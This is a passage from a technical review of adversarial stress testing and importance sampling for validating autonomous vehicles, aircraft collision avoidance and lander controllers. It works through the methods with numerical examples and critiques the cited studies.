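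The rewards are also hard to read as likelihoods, because the study replaced log p with a substitute. At each step, the adversary received a penalty of log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, or how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the mean. For a normal distribution, the correct penalty is M²/2, and the difference can change which failure scores best. In the sensor example, the substitute gives a total penalty of 9.2 for a steady error of 1.5 metres but only 2.8 for a single error of 15 metres. The search would therefore return the single error, although the steady error has a vastly higher density under the normal model.

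The substitute also penalizes small disturbances too heavily. Noise of 0.1 standard deviations at each of 100 steps receives a total penalty of 9.5 under the substitute but only 0.5 under the normal model. Koren and colleagues found that tree search could not bring its sensor noise down to zero, so part of its poor reward comes from the scoring rule.

The most useful collision needed almost no disturbance. The pedestrian who started 4 metres away kept walking, and the car, which sensed nothing beyond the kerb, reacted too late. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's sensing range past the edge of the road. Random sampling would probably have found this collision quickly too, but they did not try it. In the other two set-ups, the pedestrian was at fault for walking into the car's path, so the designers had nothing to fix.

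### Collisions that no policy could avoid

AST returns such collisions because its reward doesn't depend on who caused them. If a pedestrian running into a stopped car is more likely under p than a collision that the car causes, the adversary will produce the pedestrian's collision instead.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) therefore changed the definition of a failure. It judged the car by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that prevent collisions if everyone follows them. RSS calculates a minimum safe distance from speeds and braking limits, and prescribes a proper response when road users get closer than that. With the study's settings, for example, a car travelling at 11 m/s needs about 9 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. A collision counted as a failure only if the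 car had responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the run.

They trained one adversary with the ordinary reward and another with the RSS reward, using a single pedestrian, and drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions under the ordinary reward. Under the RSS reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them.

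The RSS rules take the car's behaviour into account, but they do not make the disturbances realistic. In the study's example of a collision caused by the car, sensor noise added by the adversary kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian. All the noise values lay between 0 and 1, so the errors never changed sign and could not cancel out. Whether the car is judged to be at fault also depends on the RSS settings. The study set the car's reaction time to zero, and a longer one would increase the safe distance.

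Comparing two systems is another way to test whether a failure was avoidable. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same random seeds and rewarded the adversary for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. If TCAS keeps the aircraft apart in an encounter where ACAS X fails, the failure was probably avoidable. The comparison is imperfect because the same seeds can produce different disturbances once the two systems behave differently.

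This search returned 27,000 runs from 2,700 starting situations. ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in 28 of those runs, which came from 10 starting situations. When the roles were reversed, TCAS had near mid-air collisions in 39 runs, from 22 starting situations. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that random sampling also shows ACAS X to be safer. But the difference between 28 and 39 is weak evidence when many of the failures share a starting situation. The method also cannot find a weakness that both systems share.

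### One failure found many times

Once an adversary has found a way to cause a failure, AST's reward encourages it to look for a more likely version of the same failure. The reward doesn't favour finding a different kind of failure. Researchers call this tendency mode collapse.

Corso and colleagues used adaptive stress testing (AST) to find 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. In all 25, the leading car had stopped and a pedestrian moved too close to it. To encourage variety, they then rewarded each new failure for its average distance from earlier ones. They calculated the distance between two paths by dividing each into the same number of segments, taking the central point of each segment, and averaging the distances between corresponding points.

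| Cause of the failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car follows the other too closely | 0 | 6 |

With the same number of search iterations, the new reward revealed two kinds of failure that ordinary AST had missed, and both pointed to weaknesses in the driving policy. But pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures, because two collisions can have the same cause and still look different on a map. The reward also trades off likelihood against novelty, so the returned failures are no longer the most likely ones. Corso and colleagues tested this change and the RSS reward separately and left combining them to future work.

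### Plausible traffic without a full probability model

AST needs a probability density for every disturbance, which a tester may not have for another driver's behaviour. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rules to decide which collisions count. It tested two learned driving policies on a simulated two-lane highway with one adversarial car, which at each step could change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. A collision was valid only if the adversary had left a safe distance when it cut in or braked, and had not accelerated into the back of the tested car.

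The required distance depends on both cars' speeds, their braking limits, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a margin of 5 metres. When both cars travel at 25 m/s, it is 10 metres, or a gap of 0.4 seconds. An automated car may be able to react in that time, but a human driver would call such a cut-in dangerous. A rule like this excludes the most extreme manoeuvres, but the remaining ones may still be rare.

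Humeniuk and colleagues compared several adversaries with the same testing budget. A genetic algorithm, which improves fixed action sequences by mutation and recombination, found more valid failures than a uniform random adversary. It also beat a reinforcement learning adversary that was rewarded for every collision, valid or not. Reinforcement learning beat the genetic algorithm only when its reward favoured valid collisions. In this test, reacting to the policy was therefore less useful than searching specifically for valid collisions.

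*Dynasto* adds a stage in which a genetic algorithm replays the learned adversary's actions from different starting positions, speeds and lanes. The abstract reports that this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learned adversary alone, although the results show about 78% more for one policy. The method found roughly 200 distinct failures per policy, which fell into about 12 patterns. In typical failures, the tested car changed lane into a neighbouring vehicle or failed to brake for a slowing car ahead.

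Random search did better when it chose starting conditions instead of actions. In the second stage, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random search for one of the policies, but the number of patterns they found did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This fits the earlier finding that random draws work better when they do not have to be coordinated over many steps.

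If recordings are available, a tester can limit how far the adversary departs from a learned traffic model. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a method of this kind, called ADV-0, for training driving policies. Its ideal adversary draws a traffic trajectory y with probability proportional to

p(y) exp(−J(y)/τ),

where p is the learned traffic model and J is the reward that the driving policy earns in that traffic. Trajectories that hurt the policy become more likely, including those that send it off the road or delay it without a collision.

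The temperature τ sets how aggressive the adversary is. Suppose that a cut-in is 1,000 times rarer than ordinary driving and reduces the policy's reward from 100 to 0. At τ = 100, the adversary chooses the cut-in about once for every 370 ordinary trajectories. At τ = 10, it chooses the cut-in about 22 times as often as ordinary driving. As τ approaches zero, the adversary chooses only the worst case. A larger τ preserves variety, which reduces the risk of mode collapse.

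ADV-0 approximates this distribution by generating candidate trajectories and estimating how badly each would affect the policy. To save time, it compares the candidates with paths the policy drove recently instead of running a new simulation for each. The estimate therefore leaves out how the policy would respond to each candidate. ADV-0 then adjusts its traffic generator to favour the more harmful candidates, and repeats the process as the policy improves. According to the paper, ADV-0 exposes varied failures, and policies trained with it cope better with rare situations they have not seen before.

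*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion model of traffic. Its method, E², steers the model towards dangerous interactions as it generates vehicle paths, adjusting only a few vehicles chosen for their influence on the scene. A penalty on the size of these adjustments limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the altered traffic and the original model. This divergence is the average of log(q/p) over trajectories drawn from q, where q is the adversary's distribution and p is the original model's. In the paper's tests, E² improved the discovery of collisions over the strongest competing method by 9.01% on the nuScenes driving dataset and by up to 21.43% on nuPlan. The proportion of invalid scenarios stayed low, and policies retrained on the generated cases became more robust.

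A limit on KL divergence also restricts which failures an adversary can produce reliably. If an event has probability P under the traffic model, an adversary that causes it in every run must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/P). For an event with a probability of one in a million, that is 13.8. Under a stricter limit, the adversary can cause the event in only some runs, and a tester who doesn't see it may wrongly credit the policy. The limit is also meaningful only to the extent that the traffic model gives accurate probabilities for rare events.

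### A lander tuned against random noise

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned adversary on a policy that controls the thrust of a simulated lunar lander, modelled as a single point. The policy first learned to land without disturbances, then continued training under random disturbances of increasing strength. The researchers then froze the policy and trained the adversary against it.

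The adversary could apply an outside force, tilt the thrust away from its intended direction and make the engine less efficient. It had to stay within the same limits as the random disturbances, and it could change each disturbance only slightly from one step to the next. Its reward was the lander's final distance from the landing pad.

The adversary found disturbance sequences that made the frozen policy land much less accurately. The paper plots this result but gives no numbers in its text. After further training against the adversary, the policy handled strong disturbances better but lost some precision under mild ones. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues call the results preliminary and conclude that random sampling alone may overestimate a policy's robustness.

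The result supports that conclusion, because a policy that handles random disturbances within certain limits can still fail under other disturbances within the same limits. But it does not show that the adversary needed to learn. Unlike typical random noise, the adversary's disturbances changed gradually and targeted the policy's weaknesses. The paper describes independent draws as the usual practice but does not state the distribution of its own random disturbances. A useful comparison would be random disturbances that change by equally small steps. If those did similar damage, the problem would be independent sampling, and the tester could fix it without training an adversary.

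The study also does not show how often a real lander would meet such disturbances. The adversary's reward lacks the log p term used in AST, so a sequence that needs a very unlikely combination of faults earns the same reward as one that needs a slightly misaligned engine. Estimating the risk to a real mission would require a model of how engine faults and outside forces develop during a descent.

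## Fitting the adversary distribution to the failures

Importance sampling uses the failures that an adversary causes to estimate how often the system would fail in operation. The tester draws runs from an adversary distribution q that favours failures, then reduces the weight of each failure according to how much more likely q made it. The method works well only if q resembles the distribution of failures, and researchers have developed several ways to find such a q.

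### Weighting each failure

The failure probability is the integral of the disturbance model p over all failing trajectories. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves it unchanged:

P(fail) = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last integral is an average over trajectories drawn from q. The tester can therefore run N of them and calculate

P̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ} p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

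A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failing trajectory that p can, but its spread depends heavily on q.

In the ten-step sensor example with independent standard normal errors, the car crashes when the errors sum to more than 15 metres, which happens once in 950,000 runs. Suppose the tester shifts the mean of every error from 0 to m and keeps the standard deviation at 1. If S is the sum of the errors, the importance weight is exp(5m² − mS). With m = 1.5, a crash at S = 15 counts as 1/77,000 of a crash, and one at S = 18 as 1/6,900,000. The average squared contribution of a run has a closed form,

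exp(10m²) Φ(−(15 + 10m)/√10),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Dividing this by P(fail)² and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of one run. Dividing that by 0.01 gives the number of runs needed for a relative standard error of 10%.

| Mean of each error under q | Runs that crash | Runs needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (q = p) | 1 in 950,000 | 95 million |
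| 1 m | 5.7% | 2,600 |
| 1.5 m | 50% | 540 |
| 2 m | 94% | 1,800 |
| 3 m | 99.9999% | 33 million |

With a shift of 1.5 metres, the tester needs about 177,000 times fewer runs than with plain Monte Carlo testing. With a shift of 3 metres, the car crashes in almost every run, but the tester loses nearly all of this gain because the simulated crashes are far more extreme than those that would occur under p. A typical set of 540 runs at that shift would give an estimate thousands of times too low. An adversary's crash rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is for estimating risk.

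### The ideal distribution and the failures it must include

The estimate would have no spread at all if every run drawn from q failed and every failure had the same weight. Only one distribution has this property:

q*(x) = 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) / P(fail).

The failure distribution q* is p restricted to failing trajectories and rescaled. Every trajectory x drawn from q* has weight p(x)/q*(x) = P(fail), so a single run would give P(fail) exactly. But the tester can't write down q* without already knowing P(fail) and which trajectories fail, so practical methods approximate it.

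If the approximation leaves out some failures, the estimate will be too low, and this may not be visible in the results. For example, a tester might use the uniform distribution on [−3, 3] as q for the normally distributed sensor errors, so that q never produces an error beyond 3 metres. Only 2.7% of trajectories drawn from p contain such an error, but roughly half of the trajectories that crash the car do. The weighted estimate would therefore settle at about half the true crash probability, however many runs the tester added.

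A q that gives every trajectory some probability can cause the same problem in practice. Suppose the car also crashes when the errors sum to less than −15, which doubles the crash probability. If q shifts every error by +1.5 metres, a run has about one chance in 10²¹ of crashing on the negative side. After 540 runs, the tester would almost certainly have seen only positive crashes, and would report about half the true probability with a standard error of about 10%. The formula is still unbiased, but only because it gives enormous weights to these extremely rare negative crashes. If the tester instead shifts the errors by +1.5 metres in half the runs and −1.5 metres in the other half, and calculates the weights from this mixture, 540 runs are again enough.

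The main methods for finding q differ in what they require and in whether they return a probability.

| Method | What it needs besides a simulator | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | A score for how close each run came to failing | Failures and a probability |
| Failure predictor | Results from weaker versions of the policy | Failures and a probability |
| Altered naturalistic driving | A traffic model and a stand-in for the tested policy | Failures and a probability |
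| Neural bridge sampling | A closeness score and its gradient, or an approximation to it | Failures and a probability |
| Inference with a known model | A simulator and policy that can be differentiated | Failures only |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | A closeness score | Failures only |

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method chooses a simple family of distributions, such as normals with adjustable means, and looks for the member closest to the failure distribution. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising this divergence amounts to fitting the family to weighted failures by maximum likelihood. Since there are usually no failures to fit at the start, the method approaches them in stages:

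1. Draw a batch of trajectories from the current q, which is p at first, and simulate them.
2. Keep the runs that came closest to failing, such as the top 10%.
3. Weight those runs by p(x)/q(x) and refit q to them.
4. Repeat until the top 10% all fail, then refit q to the weighted failures.
5. Draw a new batch from the final q and calculate the weighted estimate.

In the sensor example, the top 10% of runs drawn from p have a total error above about 4 metres. Refitting the mean to these runs moves it from 0 to 0.55 metres. With large batches, the next three rounds move the mean to 1.05, 1.52 and 1.56 metres. About 540 more runs then give an estimate with a 10% standard error. With 1,000 runs in each of the four rounds, the search and the estimate together would take roughly 5,000 runs.

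The fitted distribution is limited by the family the tester chooses. If both large positive and large negative totals crash the car, a single normal distribution can't cover both. It either stays centred between them, where crashes are rare, or drifts to one side and misses the crashes on the other. A mixture of two normals can cover both, but only if the tester knows to use two. The method also needs a score, such as miss distance, to rank runs that all passed.

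### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) tested a simulated racing driver and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, where the only result of each episode was pass or fail. The final humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to fit a distribution would have taken more episodes than the 300,000 used to train it. Earlier versions had fallen far more often, and the training records already contained those falls.

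The team trained a neural network on these records to predict f(x), the probability of failure from a starting condition x. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions from p and ran the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, they drew starting conditions from p and accepted each with probability √f(x). They ran the policy on the accepted ones and weighted the failures to correct for the selection.

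The best q is proportional to p(x)√f(x) instead of p(x)f(x) because the tester controls only the starting condition x, and the rest of the run is random. Relative to p(x), a starting condition that leads to failure one time in 100 gets a tenth of the weight of one that always does, instead of a hundredth. If x determines the outcome, f(x) is 0 or 1, so √f(x) equals f(x) and the best q is again the failure distribution.

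The median number of episodes needed to find one failure fell from 1,000 to 5 for the driver and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. The gain was much smaller for estimating the failure probability, which requires sampling all the important dangerous starting conditions rather than just one. To get within a factor of three of the true probability with 95% confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driver, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

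The method assumes that weak and strong versions of a policy fail in similar ways. If the predictor assigns a low risk to a dangerous condition, the tester will seldom try it and will often underestimate the failure probability. Training on weaker versions partly protects against this because it tends to make the predictor too pessimistic. The team also suggests running ordinary random tests in parallel and using their estimate if they find several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. Replaying old failures is less reliable. For one of the five humanoid policies, none of the starting conditions that caused falls in training made the final version fall, although it could still fall.

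### Changing ordinary traffic at a few moments

Importance weights become harder to control as the number of disturbances grows. Suppose the sensor simulation also contains 100 disturbances that have no effect on the crash, and q shifts each of them by 0.3 standard deviations. The number of runs needed for a 10% standard error then rises from 540 to about 5.2 million, because the irrelevant shifts make the weights vary much more. A highway simulation can contain hundreds of vehicles making decisions for hours, so a q that alters all of those decisions is useless for estimation.

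In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid this by altering very little of the normal traffic. They start with a traffic model built from the same Michigan recordings that Yan and colleagues used. A value learned by reinforcement learning measures how much each possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle would endanger the tested car. At critical moments, the simulator draws the most threatening vehicle's manoeuvre from a more dangerous distribution. All other vehicles, and that vehicle at other times, follow the traffic model.

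Only the altered decisions affect the weight. For example, suppose human drivers in some situation make a dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 times, and the altered distribution raises this to half the time. A crash after the cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the vehicle doesn't cut in, the run has a weight of about 2. The approach suits crashes that depend on a few decisions. To support the assumption that crashes are like this, Feng and colleagues cite US records from 2018, in which 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries came from crashes involving one or two vehicles.

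The tester usually doesn't know how the tested car will respond, so the danger values come from a stand-in driving model, called a surrogate. If the surrogate handles a situation that the tested car can't, the simulator leaves the traffic there unaltered. The estimate is still right on average, as long as the altered distributions also give every natural manoeuvre some probability. But crashes in that situation are as rare in the test as in ordinary traffic, so a short test will probably miss them and give too low an estimate.

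Feng, Sun and colleagues at Michigan (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, improved how the simulator learns when to intervene, so that the background vehicles test the car faster while the crash-rate estimate stays unbiased. They trained the networks only on safety-critical data so that routine driving didn't obscure the few moments that mattered (Michigan Engineering, 2023). They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary naturalistic simulation, but the estimated crash rate is still only as reliable as the traffic model.

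### Moving from ordinary runs to failures in stages

Another approach avoids choosing a simple family for q. Let d(x) measure how far a run stays from failing, with d(x) = 0 for every failure. The distributions

q_β(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−β d(x))

form a path from p, at β = 0, towards the failure distribution as β grows. Along this path, safe runs become steadily less likely, while the relative likelihoods of the failures stay as they were under p.

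Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, move a large set of trajectories along this path. At each stage, the method raises β, copies the trajectories that fit the new distribution best and drops many of the others. It then moves the remaining ones with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to take long steps towards likely regions. The overlap between neighbouring distributions gives the ratio of their normalising constants. The failure probability is the product of these ratios and a correction for the final samples. A probability of one in a million thus becomes a product of about six factors near one-tenth, each easy to estimate.

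Neighbouring distributions may overlap too little to give accurate ratios. The method therefore trains a normalizing flow, a neural network that reversibly reshapes a distribution, to bring each stage's distribution close to a standard normal. If the samples cover each stage's distribution well, the total effort grows with the square of log P(fail), whereas the effort of plain Monte Carlo testing grows with 1/P(fail).

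In one test, a rocket had to land within 15 metres of its target, with 100 numbers describing the wind gusts. It failed about once in 43,000 flights, according to 50 million reference simulations. With the same budget for each method, neural bridge sampling had a typical error of 10%, compared with 105% for plain Monte Carlo testing. Sinha and colleagues also compared two rocket designs and found that the failures of the less reliable one were more concentrated, so its engineers might have had fewer causes to fix.

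Staged methods don't always beat random sampling. The team tested a controller for a simulated car climbing a hill. Other researchers had formally verified the controller, but only for a starting speed of exactly zero. With a tiny random starting speed, it failed about once in 62,500 runs. The failures filled an oddly curved region that was hard to explore. Random sampling had a typical error of 49%, compared with 74% for an older staged method, 62% for the new method without its normalizing flow, and 31% for the full method.

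Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, apply Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to the failure distribution directly. They write the simulator and policy as a program that software can differentiate from start to finish. Since the boundary between safe and failing runs gives no gradient to follow, they replace it with a smooth penalty. Apart from a constant, the score of a trajectory is

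log p(x) − Δ(x)²/(2ε),

where Δ is the distance from failure and ε controls the smoothing. A small ε follows the true failure distribution closely, while a larger one makes it easier to cross between separate failure modes. They also start several independent chains of samples in different places, so that one chain stuck in a single failure mode doesn't determine the whole result.

For a neural network balancing a pendulum, the method produced about 9,800 failures in 22 minutes, while random sampling produced 30 in two minutes. The paper reports a 5- to 10-fold speedup, but these figures imply one of about 30-fold. In a simulated lunar landing, the most likely failure required the altimeter to read slightly low, then too high when the lander should have increased its thrust.

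This method samples failures but doesn't calculate their overall probability, P(fail), because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs only the shape of the failure distribution. If the chains can't cross between failure modes, the number of samples in each mode depends partly on where the chains started, so a mode with half of the samples may not account for half of the risk.

### Diffusion models trained on near-failures

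Many simulators don't provide gradients. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduced diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which needs only the disturbances and a measure of how close each run came to failure. DiFS trains a diffusion model to produce disturbance trajectories with a requested closeness to failure.

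Training begins with trajectories drawn from p. The tester then uses the model to generate runs intended to be closer to failure, simulates them and records how close they actually came. The tester sets the next threshold so that a fixed share of the new runs, such as the closest half, fall below it. The tester retrains the model on every run so far that meets the current threshold, and repeats these steps until the threshold reaches actual failure. A diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures without the tester choosing their number or shape.

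To check the results, the researchers first used brute force to collect 1,000 reference failures from the real failure distribution of each test problem. For a lunar lander with 400 disturbances per run, this took two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. DiFS used 100,000 simulations, after which 67% of its runs failed. With adaptive stress testing (AST), 91% of runs failed, but those failures lay near only 3% of the reference failures, compared with 88% for DiFS. The cross-entropy method with two normal distributions found no failures.

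The lander's failures formed two groups, which appeared to come from roughly constant errors in observed position and orientation, with the errors in one group opposite in direction to those in the other. Independent draws rarely produce such steady errors. On a ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, with 1,200 disturbances per run, 69% of DiFS runs ended in failure, and DiFS runs lay near 98% of the reference failures.

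As published, DiFS doesn't calculate importance weights, so it doesn't estimate the failure probability. It also doesn't weight its later training runs by p, so no step corrects the model if it starts to sample one kind of failure too often. The evidence that its samples follow the failure distribution comes from comparisons like these, which are possible only when brute force can find enough failures.

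Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the approach to many starting situations. In their tests, a car crosses a four-way intersection while another vehicle arrives from one of four directions, and the adversary adds errors to the car's observations of the other vehicle's position and velocity. They trained one diffusion model for each direction and gave each model the vehicles' initial positions and speeds. They also ran 771 million random simulations over three weeks as a reference.

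| Other vehicle arrives from | Collisions under p | Collisions, diffusion model | Collisions, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0% |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.69% |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 1.38% |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 1.30% |

The diffusion model was most useful where collisions were rarest. From the south, it raised the collision rate about 150,000-fold, while the cross-entropy method found no collisions. From the north, it raised the rate only sixfold after 90 hours of training, and the cross-entropy method did better. The diffusion model still matched the range of reference collisions more closely in every direction, although from the west its samples lay near only 43% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the low collision rates to a trade-off in which sampling more kinds of failure also produces more safe runs. The other vehicle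 also behaved randomly, so the same sensor errors could cause a collision in one run but not the next.

The study reports sensor noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 units, in a simulation whose lanes are 0.04 units wide. This may be a misprint, or the noise may use different units. If neither is true, the car could hardly tell where the other vehicle was, and the collision rates under p would not be those of a car with a usable sensor. The comparison between the two methods would still be valid.

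### The commercial truck trial

Researchers developed most of these methods on simple policies. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues published the first test of AST and DiFS on commercial driving software. Three of them work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that supported the study. The planner they tested samples long paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules and refines it for safety and comfort. It also has separate safety overrides. The test used the cut-in manoeuvre and the Gaussian position errors described earlier.

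Under random errors from p, the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. The team then trained AST and DiFS for 1,000 runs each and tested both on 300 new runs.

| | Random draws from p | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log density of the noise | — | −2,870 | −1,491 |
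| Average squared collision speed | — | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | — | $0.02 | $0.52 |

AST obtained collisions more efficiently, but it used much less likely noise. Average log density differed by about 1,380, a density ratio of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰. The ratio is so large because the differences add up over every step of a run, and it may also reflect collisions that happen at different times. The AST collisions were also more severe, with a typical relative speed of about 13 compared with 11 for DiFS, assuming the speeds are in metres per second.

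Warner and colleagues conclude that AST tended to repeat one pattern, while DiFS found more likely and more varied collisions. To study the AST failures, they used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of trajectories varies. The sideways errors followed one consistent pattern, but the errors along the road varied more, and the first three components explained only 40% of their variation. Grouping the failures gave three average noise patterns, each of which reproduced collisions in every scenario the team tried.

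The AST patterns also included disturbances that weren't necessary for the collision. The cut-in caused a collision only if the truck perceived the other vehicle too far to the left, but shortly before impact AST also shifted the perceived position to the right. An engineer who took the whole pattern as the cause would look for a sensor fault that changes direction, when a leftward error alone would be enough.

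The evidence that DiFS found more variety is weaker. The team didn't apply the component analysis to its failures, and its test runs contained only nine collisions. The comparison also depended on AST's settings, since its collision rate ranged from 3% to 100% in a preliminary sweep. With one learning rate, AST caused collisions in 3% of runs and had an average log density of −1,186, which is higher than DiFS's. Part of the difference may therefore come from tuning AST to cause collisions often.

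The team classified the nine DiFS collisions by the braking needed to avoid them. In four, the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s², so the team called those collisions unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

Those labels are rough. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the 1.5-second warning threshold was crossed 2.24 seconds before impact. The truck might have avoided some of the "unavoidable" collisions by braking earlier. With only nine collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the planner's share is also wide, from about 21% to 86%.

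The paper describes both methods as importance sampling but gives no weighted estimate of the collision probability. AST's adversary draws each disturbance from a distribution with a known density, so a tester could calculate weights for its collisions. But if the adversary repeats one pattern, the estimate could miss most of the risk, as in the sensor example with crashes on both sides.

The trial covered only one cut-in scenario and two variations, in which the cut-in distance was 5 metres longer or shorter. The trained AST adversary caused a collision in all 100 runs of each variation. The team didn't report how DiFS performed on the variations. Because simulation time was limited, DiFS had 1,000 training runs instead of the 50,000 to 100,000 in its original tests, which may explain its low collision rate. Nobody has yet checked whether the same sequences of position errors occur on a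 real truck or would make it crash.

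## How to choose among adversary distributions

The truck trial used adversaries designed to find failures, but a tester who wants a crash rate has different requirements for q. So the choice of q depends first on whether the tester wants to know if the system can fail, how it will probably fail, or how often it will fail.

### Which distribution suits which question

To learn whether a system can fail, the tester needs a q that covers as much of the permitted range as possible. Uniform draws work if one bad reading can cause a failure, and a learned search works if failure requires a particular combination of many disturbances. The common mistake is to draw from p, which produces ordinary conditions in nearly every run.

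To learn how the system will probably fail, the tester should choose a q that approximates the failure distribution, so that each kind of failure appears in the same proportion as it would under p. Uniform draws can make a rarer failure look more common. Suppose a car crashes if a single sensor error is between 2.8 and 3 metres, and a separate software fault also makes it crash if the error is between 0 and 0.02 metres. Uniform draws from [−3, 3] produce the large-error crash ten times as often as the small-error crash. If the real error is standard normal, the small-error crash is more than six times as common, so a tester who relied on the uniform counts would repair the wrong fault first.

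To learn how often the system fails, the tester needs a q that reaches every kind of failure and has a known density, so that the tester can compute each failure's importance weight. If failures are common enough, p itself is the simplest choice. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, used learned adversaries to build a planner that avoids likely collisions at an intersection. To compare it with the old planner, they used ordinary random runs, and counted 11 collisions in 130,000 runs for the new planner and 29 for the old. Their adversaries had learned the old planner's weaknesses, so testing both planners against them would have biased the comparison.

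### Scores for comparing adversaries

The easiest score to calculate is the failure rate, the share of an adversary's runs that fail. A high rate means that little simulation time is spent on runs without failures. But an adversary that only replays one known crash has a failure rate of 100%, and the tester learns nothing after the first run.

The average log density under p is higher for plausible disturbances, but it can also mislead. In the ten-step sensor example with independent standard normal errors, the most likely crash has a log density of −11.25, leaving out constants, while crashes drawn from the failure distribution average about −16.7. An adversary that repeats the most likely crash therefore scores higher than one that samples crashes in their true proportions.

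Severity, measured for example by impact speed, helps a developer decide what to fix first. Validity is the share of failures that satisfy a plausibility rule, such as the safe-distance rule in *Dynasto*, so its usefulness depends on how good that rule is.

None of these scores measures whether the adversary has missed a kind of failure. Wang and colleagues check for this with density and coverage, which compare the adversary's runs with a reference set of failures found by random sampling from p. In the standard definition, each reference failure is the centre of a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one adversary run. Density is the average number of balls that an adversary run falls into, divided by k. Density is low if the runs are unlike real failures, and it can exceed 1 if they cluster around the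 most typical ones. With k = 5 and equally large sets, a perfect sampler would average a density of 1 and a coverage of about 97%.

Wang and colleagues scored two versions of each adversary against more than 1,000 reference collisions for each direction the other vehicle could come from. The full version, the diffusion model from the earlier intersection study, takes 1,000 steps to generate a sample. The fast version is a second network trained to imitate the full one in a single step, and it generates samples about 90 times faster.

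| Other vehicle arrives from | Collision rate, full / fast | Density, full / fast | Coverage, full / fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 21.3% / 26.7% | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.74 |
| West | 0.94% / 1.40% | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 0.31 |
| East | 1.60% / 1.64% | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.58 |
| North | 0.48% / 2.32% | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.20 |

The fast version has a higher collision rate and lower coverage than the full version in all four directions. From the north, it causes collisions nearly five times as often but covers only a fifth of the reference collisions, compared with nine-tenths for the full version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fast version may have settled on a smaller set of likely failures. It is still the better choice for finding one crash quickly, but a tester who wants a list of the planner's faults would be misled by the collision rate in all four directions.

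Density and coverage require a reference set of failures, but testers hardly need a learned adversary for a system that fails often enough to supply that set. In practice, testers can use these metrics to choose a method on a simpler system, or on an early version of the policy, and then apply that method to the mature policy. This assumes that the methods would rank the same on both.

### Re-using old runs under a new model

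When better sensor data changes p, the tester may not need new simulations. If the policy and simulator are unchanged, the same disturbances still lead to the same outcomes, so the tester can keep the old runs and recalculate their importance weights under the new p.

The usual measure of what survives is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of run i. It equals the number of runs if all weights are equal and falls towards one if a single run has nearly all the weight.

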